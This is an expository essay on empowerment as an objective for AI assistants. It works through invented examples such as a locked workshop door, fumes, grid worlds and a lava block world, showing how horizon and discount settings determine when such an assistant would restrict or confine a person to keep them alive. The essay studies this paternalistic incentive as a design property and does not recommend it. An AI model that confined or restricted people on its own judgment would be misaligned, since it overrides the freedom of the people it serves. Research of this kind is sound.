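# How horizon length and discounting set the weight of survival in empowerment objectives

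## What empowerment measures and where survival enters it

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can determine which future state comes about. Researchers introduced it in 2005 as a general motivation for agents with no particular task. Some now propose it as an objective for AI assistants. The assistant would act to give a person as much influence over the future as possible, instead of guessing what they want. In these models a dead person has no influence, so the assistant has a reason to keep the person alive, and sometimes to restrict them in order to do so.

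An assistant can lock the door of a workshop or leave it open while the person it assists is inside. With the door locked, the person could bring about 64 distinguishable situations in the coming hour. Leaving it open raises that number to 1,024 by giving them access to the rest of the building, but the way there passes a machine that kills one in every thousand people who walk by. (These figures are invented.) Nobody has told the assistant what the person wants to do out there or how bad a death would be. It chooses based only on the person's empowerment, so any tendency to keep the door locked must come from how its designers defined that measure.

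### Bits, mutual information and channel capacity

Empowerment is measured in bits. A choice among N equally selectable outcomes is log₂ N bits, so two outcomes give one bit, four give two, and 1,024 give ten. Leaving the machine aside, the person in the workshop has 6 bits with the door locked and 10 bits with it open. Opening the door therefore adds only four bits, even though it makes sixteen times as many outcomes available.

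Counting actions would not do as a measure, because many actions lead to the same result and some lead to different results on different days. Information theory handles both problems with a quantity called mutual information, which is the average amount that one variable reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the average uncertainty about its value, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose a panel has two buttons, each wired to its own lamp. If a person presses each button half the time, an observer who sees the lamps learns one bit about which button the person pressed. If the person always presses the left button, there is no uncertainty for the lamps to remove, so the mutual information is zero even though the panel works as well as before.

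Channel capacity avoids this dependence on habit because it is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing X could produce. For the panel, it is one bit whatever the person usually does. If a fault makes each button light the wrong lamp one time in ten, the capacity falls to about 0.53 bits. If instead no lamp lights one time in ten, the capacity is 0.9 bits, because the observer can tell when a press has failed.

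### The n-step definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, treated the world as such a channel. An agent's sequence of actions is the signal that goes in, and what the agent's sensor registers afterwards is the signal that comes out. Their n-step empowerment is the capacity of that channel over n actions:

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ)

A₁ to Aₙ are the n actions, Sₙ is the sensor reading after the last of them, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. An agent has zero empowerment if all hundred of its actions produce the same reading, and one bit if it can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states. Later work often uses the full state of the world instead of the sensor reading.

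The definition contains two simplifications. First, it counts only the end state, so two routes to the same place are one outcome. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv noted in *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year, that one could use the whole sequence of readings instead. Second, the agent fixes all n actions in advance, which researchers call the open-loop form. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses a version in which the person reacts to events along the way and the whole path counts. Empowerment under this version is never smaller than the open-loop value.

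In a deterministic world, empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of reachable states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive this in their survey, *Empowerment*. Each action sequence leads to exactly one end state, so H(Sₙ|A) is zero and only H(Sₙ) remains to maximize. This entropy is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, and its value is then log₂ N.

Klyubin and colleagues used the example of an infinite grid on which an agent can move in four directions or stand still. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. For five steps that is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits, although there are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. When they added a box that the agent could push and perceive, five-step empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the same cell with the box in a different place now counted as a different outcome. When the agent could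 push the box but not perceive it, the gain disappeared. N therefore depends on how finely a designer describes the world as well as on what a person can do in it.

### Why death scores zero

No agent could die in those first experiments, but in a footnote Klyubin and colleagues considered adding a predator. They wrote that the natural way to do so is to assume that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead, which drops its empowerment to zero. A dead agent can reach only one state, and log₂ 1 = 0. Death is therefore an absorbing state, meaning one the agent cannot leave. To keep empowerment defined when an agent dies before the n steps are over, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues repeat the absorbing state for the remaining steps.

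Salge and colleagues called vanishing empowerment equivalent to death from the empowerment perspective, which gives an agent "a natural drive for death aversion". Death implies zero empowerment, but zero empowerment does not imply death, because empowerment is also zero when a living person's actions make no difference, as in total confinement. The measure puts death and confinement on one scale, and confinement that leaves the person even two distinguishable outcomes scores above death. This makes the measure awkward for an assistant that might protect people by confining them.

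Survival enters an empowerment objective at two points. The first is the score of a single living state. If the person may die before the n steps are over, their actions no longer fully determine where they end up, which lowers the score. When the risk of death doesn't depend on their actions, the size of the loss depends on the survival probability S, the chance of being alive at the end of the n steps.

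Second, an assistant normally adds up the person's empowerment over all the states its behavior leads to, and every term after the person's death is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note in a footnote that they compare scores at one fixed state, whereas a deployed objective would aggregate over the states visited, which can change how a policy scores.

The single-state score and the sum over later steps can even change in opposite directions. If a person could reliably choose to die, death would count as one more reachable outcome, raising the total from 1,024 to 1,025. The single-state score would rise slightly, and the loss from dying would appear only in the sum over later steps.

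### From an agent's own options to a person's

The 2005 papers concern an agent's influence over its own future. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, proposed that a robot could also use empowerment as a heuristic for protecting its human partner. The person's actions are then the channel's input, and the robot's behavior is part of the channel. For example, if the robot locks a door, it changes which end states the person's actions can bring about.

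Three later proposals turned this idea into objectives for assistants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added the person's estimated empowerment, multiplied by a coefficient, to the assistant's ordinary reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) had the assistant maximize a discounted sum of the person's empowerment over time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replaced channel capacity with a measure of how many possible goals a person could attain, giving more weight to goals the person would attain reliably and soon.

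The change to goals addresses a known weakness of channel capacity, which rewards influence over things nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues constructed a case with four goals and three time steps. A robot policy that gives the person a board of seven useless switches and blocks all four goals scores 9 bits. A policy that makes every goal attainable scores about 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximized capacity would choose the policy with the switches.

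The proposals also differ in the behavior they assume when measuring influence. The measure Klyubin and colleagues defined is potential empowerment, the most influence a person could have from a given state. Myers and colleagues instead maximize effective empowerment, the influence a person has given how they and the assistant actually behave. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a hiker on a mountain. Under a policy that seeks potential empowerment, the hiker climbs to the peak and stays there, because every trail is open from the top. Policies with high effective empowerment take the hiker down, each by a different trail.

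The choice between potential and effective empowerment can greatly change how much weight survival gets. Someone who does exactly the same thing every day may have 10 bits of potential empowerment, but their effective empowerment is zero because their actions carry no information. If an assistant maximizes effective empowerment and expects the habit to last, the person's death would not lower its score.

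### Three settings for time

An assistant's objective usually contains three settings that concern time, and people refer to any of them as "the horizon".

The measurement horizon is how far ahead the person's influence counts. In n-step empowerment, it is n. Suppose the door is four steps from where the person stands. With n = 3, they cannot get through it in time, so their empowerment at that spot does not depend on whether the door is locked or on the machine behind it. With n = 10, the rooms and the machine both affect their empowerment.

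The planning discount, γ, is the factor by which the assistant multiplies the value of empowerment for each step it lies in the future. At γ = 0.9, a bit of empowerment ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 of a bit today, and at γ = 0.99 about 0.90. The discount is separate from the number of steps over which the assistant measures empowerment. An assistant that measures empowerment over only three steps but has a γ close to 1 still takes account of the door, because in a few steps the person may be standing in front of it, and their three-step empowerment there depends on the lock.

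An episode's length is the number of steps before a training run or experiment resets. If the assistant sums empowerment only to the end of the episode, a death on step 990 of 1,000 removes at most the last few steps of empowerment, however little the assistant discounts later steps.

Du and colleagues set three quantities separately: a time horizon T for the measure, a discount for the sum of rewards, and a limit of 1,000 steps in their grid experiments. Myers and colleagues use a single number, γ, for the first two. They draw the future state from a random number of steps ahead, using a geometric distribution with an average of roughly 1/(1 − γ), and discount later empowerment by the same γ. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 shortens the typical look-ahead from about 100 steps to about 10 and also makes the assistant less patient. Heitzig and Potham use one discount for how soon a person attains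 a goal and another for the robot's planning, and their model ends in terminal states rather than after a fixed number of steps. "Shortening the horizon" of an empowerment objective can therefore mean different things in each of these systems, with different effects on how much a death reduces the objective's value.

### The weight of survival and protective pressure

An empowerment objective expresses options and survival in the same unit, so it sets how much of one can be traded for the other. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, written for his fictional robots, forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm through inaction, and it sets no such tradeoff between safety and anything else.

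The weight of survival is how much of a person's options the assistant would give up to remove a stated risk of death. To find it, one calculates the objective's value for a person who has N reachable outcomes and faces the risk, then finds the smaller number of outcomes that gives the same value without the risk. The weight is the gap between the two numbers, expressed in bits or as a share of the options. Suppose an assistant would accept a cut from 1,024 outcomes to 512, but no further, to remove a risk of one in a thousand. Its weight for that risk would be one bit, or half the person's options. It would not lock a workshop door to remove the risk if locking it left only 64 outcomes, but it would if locking it left 600. The weight means little unless the risk is stated, because the same objective gives a different weight for a risk of one in a hundred.

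Designers can do this calculation before training an assistant, because it needs only the formula of the objective, the number of reachable outcomes, the risk, the horizon and discount settings, and the value they assign to death. The result describes an assistant that maximizes its objective exactly and knows the true risk, but a trained system may do neither.

Protective pressure is the incentive an objective gives an assistant to restrict a person in order to keep them alive. It depends on the weight of survival and on what else the assistant can do. If the assistant can switch off the machine behind the door, even a very high weight gives it no reason to lock the door, but the same weight may be enough to make it lock the person in when it has no other way to protect them.

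Heitzig and Potham expect something similar from their goal-based objective. They suggest that a robot that gives weight to a person's future power will compare the power a dangerous tool gives the person now with the power the person would lose if injured, and will hand over the tool only if it estimates that the person will most probably not be harmed. They offer this as a hypothesis without formal analysis, and do not give the probability of harm at which the robot would refuse.

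## How a fixed horizon trades options against the risk of death

For n-step empowerment, a short calculation gives the risk of death at which an assistant starts to restrict a person. The calculation is simplest when the person's actions don't affect the risk. The person can avoid the machine behind the workshop door, so suppose instead that an open door lets in fumes that kill the person with a probability of 0.001 per time step, wherever in the building they go. Locking the door keeps the fumes out but, as before, leaves the person 64 outcomes instead of 1,024.

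### Death as a lost message

In an erasure channel, the receiver gets either the symbol the sender chose or a blank. The person in the workshop is like the sender. They choose one of N outcomes, and n steps later the world is either in the state they chose or in the single state that follows their death. Death corresponds to the blank and has probability 1 − S.

LNTwww's *Exercise 3.11*, a worked problem in an online course from the Technical University of Munich, derives the capacity of such a channel for any number of symbols. With N outcomes and a survival probability of S, the derivation is:

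H(Y) = S log₂ N + h(S)

H(Y|X) = h(S)

C = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = S log₂ N

X is the outcome the person chooses, Y is the state n steps later, and h(S) is the uncertainty about whether the person survives. Knowing X does not reduce that uncertainty, so h(S) appears in both the entropy of Y and the entropy of Y given X, and cancels. The person has log₂ N bits with probability S and none otherwise.

The derivation assumes that the person chooses all N outcomes equally often. The problem sheet *Exercises to calculate channel capacity* proves, for four symbols, that no other pattern of choices does better. The proof adds a variable that records whether an erasure occurred. Someone who knows that variable can learn at most two more bits from the output, and only when the message got through.

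LNTwww gives an example with four symbols and an erasure probability of 0.2, for which the capacity is 1.6 bits. A person with four outcomes and a 20 percent chance of dying would therefore score 1.6 bits, compared with 2 bits for a person in no danger. Taking away one of the four outcomes to remove the entire risk would lower the score to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so an assistant maximizing this score would leave the risk in place.

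If the hazard q is the same in every step, the survival probability is (1 − q)ⁿ, and n-step empowerment is

E = (1 − q)ⁿ × log₂ N

An assistant that compares this score with the score of a safe but restricted person is indifferent when the restricted person has N′ = N^S outcomes, because then log₂ N′ = S log₂ N. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states an agent can bring about. For a person who may die, that effective number is N^S.

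In the workshop, the locked room is worth 6 bits and the open building is worth 10 × S bits, where S is the person's chance of surviving to the horizon. The assistant therefore locks the door once S falls below 0.6. At a hazard of 0.001 per step, this first happens at a horizon of 511 steps. With a horizon of 510 steps, the assistant leaves the door open, although the person has an almost 40 percent chance of dying before the horizon ends.

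### What the assistant would give up at each horizon

The table below shows the same trade for a person with 1,024 outcomes and a hazard of 0.001 per step. Both figures are invented, and only the horizon changes from row to row. The fourth column gives N^S, the smallest number of safe outcomes the assistant would accept to remove the hazard.

| Horizon n | Survival probability S | Empowerment (bits) | Safe outcomes accepted | Share of outcomes given up |
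|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 9.99 | 1,017 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.990 | 9.90 | 956 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.905 | 9.05 | 529 | 48% |
| 500 | 0.606 | 6.06 | 67 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 3.68 | 13 | 99% |

At 100 steps the hazard reduces empowerment by less than one bit out of ten, but the assistant would give up almost half of the person's outcomes to eliminate it. This is because losing one bit halves the number of outcomes, however many bits the person started with. As long as q × n is small, the loss is roughly q × n × log₂ N bits, so doubling the horizon roughly doubles the weight of survival in bits.

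The share of a person's outcomes that the assistant would take away to protect them from the same hazard also grows with the number of outcomes they have. At a horizon of 100 steps, the assistant would accept 3.5 outcomes in place of 4, a loss of 12 percent, but about 280,000 in place of 1,048,576, a loss of 73 percent.

This makes the result sensitive to details unrelated to the danger. Suppose the workshop also has 33 independent light switches, which the person can reach whether or not the door is locked, and the designer includes their positions in the description of the world. With the door locked, the person has 6 + 33 = 39 bits. With it open, they have 43 bits if they live, but at a horizon of 100 steps the hazard reduces this to about 38.9. The assistant therefore locks the door, whereas without the switches it would have left the door open because that scored three bits higher. Death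 would also end the person's control of the switches, so each switch adds about 0.095 bits to the loss from the hazard.

A designer can add outcomes by giving the person something worthwhile to do or by recording the world in finer detail, and either one raises the weight of survival. The first increase could be defended, since a person with more to lose has a stronger reason to avoid a risk, but finer detail alone doesn't give the person more to lose.

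The length of a time step also matters. If a step is one minute, a hazard of 0.001 per step leaves the person an average of less than 17 hours to live, which is an emergency. At a hazard of one in a million per step, the assistant would need a horizon of 100,000 steps to accept 529 outcomes in place of 1,024. We can therefore infer little from n about how strongly the objective favors protecting the person unless we also know how long a step lasts and how dangerous it is.

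Researchers who compute the capacity over all action sequences usually keep the horizon n small, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with n. Jung and colleagues typically used three or five steps. With a five-step horizon, an assistant would give up only about 35 of the 1,024 outcomes to avoid a 0.001 risk of death at each step.

### Letting the number of outcomes grow

The table keeps N at 1,024 for every horizon, but a person with more time can usually reach more states. On the open grid that Klyubin and colleagues described, N is 2n² + 2n + 1. A longer horizon there adds outcomes but lowers the chance of living to reach any of them. The next table applies the hazard of 0.001 to that grid.

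| Horizon n | Reachable cells N | Bits without the hazard | Bits with the hazard | Safe cells accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 221 | 7.79 | 7.71 | 209 |
| 100 | 20,201 | 14.30 | 12.94 | about 7,900 |
| 180 | 65,161 | 15.99 | 13.36 | about 10,500 |
| 500 | 501,001 | 18.93 | 11.48 | about 2,900 |
| 1,000 | 2,002,001 | 20.93 | 7.70 | about 208 |

Empowerment with the hazard peaks near n = 180. Before that, each extra step adds more empowerment through new cells than it removes through the risk of death. Beyond that, the risk outweighs the new cells, because N grows only as the square of n and its logarithm grows even more slowly, while the survival probability falls by the same factor at every step. By n = 1,000, the person's empowerment is slightly lower than at n = 10.

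The assistant's willingness to restrict the person rises with the horizon and has no such peak. At 10 steps, it would accept limiting the person to 95 percent of the cells in exchange for safety, at 100 steps to 39 percent, and at 180 steps to 16 percent. At 1,000 steps, it would rate a safe enclosure of about 208 cells, which is smaller than the area the person can cover in ten steps, as highly as the whole plain of two million cells.

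The peak comes much later in a branching world, where every sequence of actions leads to a different state. If the person has b actions at each step, N is bⁿ and empowerment without the hazard is n log₂ b. One more step adds log₂ b bits, while the hazard removes a share q of the n log₂ b bits already there. The two amounts balance near n = 1/q for any b, so a hazard of 0.001 puts the peak near 1,000 steps. With two actions per step, the person's empowerment at that horizon is 368 bits, compared with 1,000 bits without the hazard.

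Salge, Glackin and Polani describe in their survey how to produce such a branching world. If an agent could sense every action it had taken, each action sequence would leave it in a distinguishable state, even if it only walked around the same few rooms. A designer can therefore move the peak from step 180 to step 1,000 by adding a complete record of past actions to the description of the world. People who can rearrange objects as well as walk probably fall between the grid and the branching world.

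The peak also moves with the hazard and the kind of world. At q = 0.01, it comes near n = 27 on the grid and near n = 100 in the branching world. A designer who picks the horizon where people score highest will therefore pick a different horizon for each hazard level and each kind of world.

### Long horizons in a bounded world

A building has a limited number of places, so once the horizon is long enough for a person to reach all of them, extending it adds nothing to N. Klyubin and colleagues computed five-step empowerment for every cell of a 10-by-10 maze. The values ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, which correspond to about 11 reachable cells from the worst-connected position and about 46 from the best.

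In the survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani, when the horizon in this maze grows to 100 steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other in time. It has 100 reachable cells, or 6.64 bits of empowerment, wherever it starts, so it has no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who are too powerful to find any structure in the world and have to act through more limited beings. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) found that empowerment was mostly uniform across a gridworld at 32 steps, and proposed a discounted sum over many horizons as a remedy.

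Neither of these worlds includes a risk of death. If we add one, the score of each cell in the 100-step maze becomes 6.64 × S. Since 6.64 is the same for every cell, the ranking of cells depends only on the survival term, S.

If an assistant can bring a person to either the best-connected cell, which carries an immediate risk of death, or the worst-connected one, its choice depends on its horizon. With a horizon of five steps, it chooses the best-connected cell unless the risk there exceeds about 37 percent, because the worst-connected cell's empowerment of 3.46 is 63 percent of the best-connected cell's 5.52. With a horizon of 100 steps, a risk of one in a million is enough to make it choose the worst-connected cell, because it no longer counts the better connections as a benefit.

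Once empowerment saturates, a permanent restriction still lowers the person's score, but a temporary one may not. A wall that permanently confines the person to 20 cells lowers their score from 6.64 to 4.32 bits at any horizon long enough to cover the maze, so the assistant would build it only to prevent a risk of death above 35 percent. Suppose the assistant instead locks the person in one cell for 50 steps and measures their empowerment over 1,000. The 950 steps left after the door opens are enough to reach every cell in the maze, so their score is still 6.64 bits, and the assistant will use the lock if it lowers the risk of death at all. A measure that counted the whole path instead of the end state would reflect the 50 lost steps.

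Very short horizons also reduce the differences in empowerment between states. Salge, Glackin and Polani point out that with a one-step horizon, an agent in a room whose walls are a single step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. An assistant using that horizon could confine a person to the room without lowering the person's score, but it would have little reason to, since a single step contains little risk.

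### Dangers that strike once

A constant hazard adds up over the horizon, which is why the horizon has such a large effect in the tables. But many dangers occur only once, such as a bridge that may collapse as the person crosses it or an operation that may kill the patient. If such a danger kills with probability p and there is no other risk, the survival probability is 1 − p at every horizon that includes it, and the person loses a share p of their bits.

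If a person has 1,024 possible outcomes, a one-off risk of death of one in a thousand reduces their empowerment by 0.01 bits, and the assistant would accept leaving them with only 1,017 safe outcomes to remove that risk. It would accept 955 to remove a risk of one in a hundred, and 32 to remove a risk of one in two. These numbers are the same for horizons of 10 and 1,000 steps if the number of outcomes, N, is the same. If N grows with the horizon, the share of bits lost stays equal to the risk of death, but the number of bits lost rises slowly, in proportion to log₂ N.

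A fixed-horizon objective ignores any danger beyond the horizon. If the bridge will collapse at step 50, an assistant with a horizon of 49 steps gives that risk no weight, while one with a horizon of 50 steps gives it full weight. With the longer horizon, a death at step 50 counts as much as a death at step 2, because the person is dead in the end state either way. Shortening the horizon therefore steadily reduces the incentive to protect the person from a constant hazard, but the incentive to protect them from a one-off danger stays the same until that danger falls outside the horizon, and then disappears.

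Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, simulated an agent in one corner of a small block world inspired by the computer game Minecraft, with lava spreading from another corner. The agent died if it came next to lava, and after that its commands to move had no effect. It chose each action by estimating how many locations it could reach in 15 steps, using a random sample of 1,000 action sequences.

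The lava advanced once every five turns, so it could spread only three times within the agent's horizon. At first the lava made little difference to the agent's choices. The agent moved to the middle of the world, where it estimated that each available action led to a state with between 55 and 65 reachable locations. From about turn 10, these estimates began to fall as lava cut off more of the sampled sequences. The agent then built a small island, dug a cave and sealed the entrance, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. The researchers saw no agent die in about 50 trials.

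A horizon of 15 steps was long enough in the lava example because the lava moved slowly and the agent could still escape when the threat came into range. The same horizon would not help against a danger that is already inescapable 15 steps before it kills. The safety a given horizon provides therefore depends on how early the agent must act to escape, and the formula for n-step empowerment has no term for this.

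### Deaths a person can avoid

The examples so far involve deaths that the person cannot prevent or, in the lava case, a danger closing in on the agent. The original machine behind the workshop door kills only people who walk past it. This changes the calculation because potential empowerment is a maximum over all the ways a person could act, including staying in the workshop.

With the door open, the person can still do everything they could do with it locked, with the same results. New action sequences can't lower the maximum, since they can always be given a probability of zero. Even if the machine killed everybody who passed, death would count as a 65th outcome, and empowerment would be 6.02 bits with the door open, instead of 6 with it locked. If the machine killed one in a thousand, opening the door would raise empowerment to about 9.99 bits. An assistant that considers only the potential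 empowerment of the present state would never lock the door against this machine, however dangerous it was.

Jung and colleagues show the effect in a small world with two actions and three states, one of them absorbing. From one of the other states, the two actions lead to different states, and as the horizon grows, more of the possible action sequences end in the absorbing state. If the agent picks sequences uniformly at random, its effective number of outcomes falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps. Under the distribution that maximizes information, the number stays at 2 at every horizon, because that distribution gives no weight to surplus sequences that end in the same state.

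They also describe a state with a capacity of one bit, in which 99 of 100 actions have the same result and one has a different result. If the shared result were death, 99 of the actions would kill a person in that state, yet that person would still have higher potential empowerment than a safe person whose actions make no difference. Estimators that do not compute capacity, such as one that assumes uniformly random actions, would give this state a value close to zero.

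The block-world agents behaved as this account predicts. In one of Salge and colleagues' worlds, a stream of lava separated the agent from a larger area of land. Nearly all agents immediately picked up a block of earth, placed it over the lava and crossed. Agents in the sealed caves sometimes stood directly under the ceiling, where removing one block would have let the lava in and killed them. The estimate for removing the block was zero, so they didn't do it, but they had no reason to avoid standing there. An assistant that applied the same measure to a person would let them work next to a lethal drop as long as they could choose not to step over it.

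The same experiments show that empowerment has a weakness because it counts options no agent would sensibly use. One type of agent could dig but couldn't climb, so it could never get out of a hole it dug. It usually stayed on the surface, where it could reach nine locations, but its empowerment estimate also included the underground locations it could have dug to. Salge and colleagues mention a proposed measure called sustainable empowerment, which counts only states from which the agent could return. That measure would exclude death and any place the agent could enter but never leave.

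Whether the calculation treats a death as avoidable can also depend on whether empowerment is defined in open-loop form, where the person commits to every movement beforehand. Suppose a forklift drives through the workshop at an unpredictable moment, and anyone who sees it coming can step aside. The open-loop calculation treats a death there as unavoidable because the person can't react. Salge, Glackin and Polani expected that letting the agent react would make little difference in most scenarios, though they cite an example in which feedback raised empowerment. When a danger gives warning, however, reacting can prevent the whole loss of empowerment. If the forklift hits one in ten people who don't look, wherever they stand, the open-loop score for 1,024 outcomes is 9 bits, and an assistant would confine the person to just over 512 outcomes to keep the forklift away. If the person can look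 and step aside without giving up any outcomes, the score is 10 bits and the assistant has no reason to confine them.

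## When a discount factor raises the weight of survival and when it does not

When an assistant sums a person's empowerment over time, the planning discount γ gives a score t steps away a weight of γᵗ, and a death removes every later term. A smaller γ reduces both the weight of those lost terms and the value of the freedom that a restriction takes away. For some dangers these two effects cancel, so a smaller γ does not weaken the incentive to protect people. The worked figures below are illustrative and use invented risks.

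### A discount works like an extra hazard

Suppose a living person always has E bits of empowerment, and the assistant measures it over so few steps that the hazard q hardly lowers any single score. The person is alive after t steps with probability (1 − q)ᵗ, so the expected discounted sum is

V = E + γ(1 − q)E + γ²(1 − q)²E + … = E / (1 − γ(1 − q))

The discount factor and the chance of surviving a step affect the value only through their product. The value is 100E if the assistant uses γ = 0.99 and the person is in no danger, and it is also 100E if the assistant does not discount but believes the person has a 1 percent chance of dying in each step. If the person in the first case has a 0.1 percent chance of dying in each step, the value falls to about 91E.

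This equivalence is familiar in reinforcement learning. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, read γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step. They take the idea from Sozou (1998), who argued that a future reward is worth less if the agent may not live to collect it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) extends this reading to risks that change over time, and weights each reward by the probability that the process has not ended before the reward arrives.

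An assistant can lower q, for example by locking a door, but it cannot change γ. With a low γ, it acts as if the person were about to disappear anyway, so it gains little by removing a real danger.

A designer who overlooks the equivalence may count death twice. Suppose people have a 1 percent chance of dying at each step, and the designer sets γ to 0.99 to account for it. If the assistant's world model also includes that risk, the combined factor is 0.9801, and the average look-ahead is about 50 steps instead of 100. Heitzig and Potham describe a variant of their objective in which each person has their own discount, and suggest life expectancy could inform it. A designer who did this would have to leave the same deaths out of the world model.

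### Lasting hazards and lasting restrictions

The fumes in the workshop are a lasting hazard, and a permanently locked door is a lasting restriction. If the lock leaves the person safe with E′ bits, the discounted sum is E′ / (1 − γ). Setting this equal to the value of the open building gives the share of the person's bits that the assistant would give up:

1 − E′/E = γq / (1 − γ + γq)

The denominator is the chance per step that the person's empowerment stops counting, through either the discount or death. The numerator is the part due to death, which is the only part that the lock can remove. For a hazard of 0.001 and a person with 1,024 outcomes, the trade looks like this:

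| Discount γ | Average look-ahead (steps) | Share of bits given up | Safe outcomes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9% | 963 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9% | 548 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50% | 32 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 91% | 2 |

Here a γ closer to 1 greatly raises the weight of survival. The assistant would give up half the bits when 1 − γ is about equal to the hazard. In the workshop, where locking the door cuts the person's empowerment from 10 bits to 6, the assistant locks it once γ exceeds about 0.9985, an average look-ahead of 668 steps.

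With a fixed horizon, the assistant locked the same door at 511 steps. The discounted sum restricts the person less because it also counts the steps before the person dies. The gap widens as the look-ahead grows. At a fixed horizon of 10,000 steps, the person has almost no chance of being alive at the end, and the assistant would give up practically all of the person's bits. With γ = 0.9999, it would still keep 9 percent of them. As long as γ is below 1, the share it would give up never reaches 100 percent, so this assistant would never accept permanent total confinement to remove a lasting hazard.

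The effect of a given γ, like that of a fixed horizon, depends on the length of a step. Suppose a danger kills one person in a thousand each year. With steps of one year, an assistant with γ = 0.99 would give up 9 percent of the person's bits to remove the danger. With the same γ, the share falls to about 0.03 percent for steps of one day and about three parts in a billion for steps of one second. A designer who makes an assistant decide more often without adjusting γ therefore removes almost all the weight it places on slow dangers.

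The formula also assumes that the assistant knows the hazard. Fedus and colleagues, following Sozou, show that if the assistant's beliefs about the hazard follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is 1/(1 + kt). At long delays, this chance falls more slowly than it would under a known hazard, because a person who has lasted a long time probably faces a low hazard. With a mean of 0.001, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 9 percent, compared with less than 0.005 percent if the hazard is known to be 0.001.

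In the workshop example, this uncertainty lowers the weight of survival. At γ = 0.999, the assistant would give up about 40 percent of the person's bits instead of 50, and at γ = 0.9999, about 80 percent instead of 91. At γ = 0.99, the difference is less than one percentage point because the two survival curves barely differ over the first 100 steps.

Dangers that the assistant cannot remove have the same effect as a lower γ. Suppose the person in the workshop also has an incurable illness with a hazard of 0.001 per step. With γ = 0.9999, the assistant would give up 48 percent of the person's bits to remove the fumes, compared with 91 percent for a healthy person. The sick person keeps more freedom because the assistant expects removing the fumes to extend their life by less. This result comes from how the sum is calculated, not from anything the sick person has said about risk, though some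 people might welcome it.

### Immediate dangers

Suppose instead that the danger comes only once, in the next moment, and only a permanent restriction can prevent it. Without the restriction, the person survives with probability 1 − p and then faces no further risk, so the value is (1 − p)E / (1 − γ). With the restriction, the value is E′ / (1 − γ). The factor 1 − γ cancels when the two are compared, so at any γ the assistant would accept the restriction if it removed less than a share p of the bits.

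A person with 1,024 outcomes and a one-in-a-thousand risk would therefore keep only 1,017 of them, whether γ is 0.9 or 0.9999, the same number as under a fixed horizon. With a lower γ, the assistant gives less weight to the life that the person would lose, but the weight of the options they would lose falls by the same factor. Lowering γ would not make the assistant less protective against dangers of this kind.

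The result depends slightly on when the assistant counts the first score. If the person has one full step of empowerment before the danger strikes, the share is γp instead of p. A similar choice affects lasting hazards. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) multiplies both the discount and the current reward by a chance of continuing that depends on the state and action, and uses this to train simulated bodies to walk within limits on forces and joint torques. Under this convention, a person who dies during a step earns nothing for that step, and the share for a lasting hazard becomes q / (1 − γ + γq). The two conventions nearly agree when γ is close to 1, but at γ = 0 the first gives survival no weight, while the second gives it a share q.

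If the danger lies d steps ahead and the assistant must impose the permanent restriction now, the discount no longer cancels. The restriction reduces the person's options from the start, but the death would only remove the terms after step d. The assistant would then give up a share γᵈp of those options. At γ = 0.9, the bridge that will collapse at step 50 gets 0.5 percent of the weight of an immediate danger, compared with 61 percent at γ = 0.99 and 95 percent at γ = 0.999. A fixed horizon gives the bridge full weight or none, depending on whether the horizon extends past the collapse.

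But an assistant that can wait has no reason to restrict the person 50 steps early. It can leave them free and close the bridge just before step 50. The loss and the benefit then begin at the same time, so γ cancels again and the share is p. In this case a low γ postpones the restriction without making it less severe. It prevents the restriction only if the assistant has to act early, for example because the person is about to travel out of its reach.

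### Confinement that ends

A temporary restriction takes away options now in exchange for a longer life later. Suppose the assistant can lock the person in a place where their actions make no difference for k steps, and that this removes a one-off risk p of dying immediately. The person has zero bits during the confinement and E bits in every step afterwards. The assistant compares

γᵏE / (1 − γ) with (1 − p)E / (1 − γ)

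and chooses confinement when p is greater than 1 − γᵏ. The following table gives that threshold.

| Discount γ | Locked in for 10 steps | Locked in for 100 steps | Locked in for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.9999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

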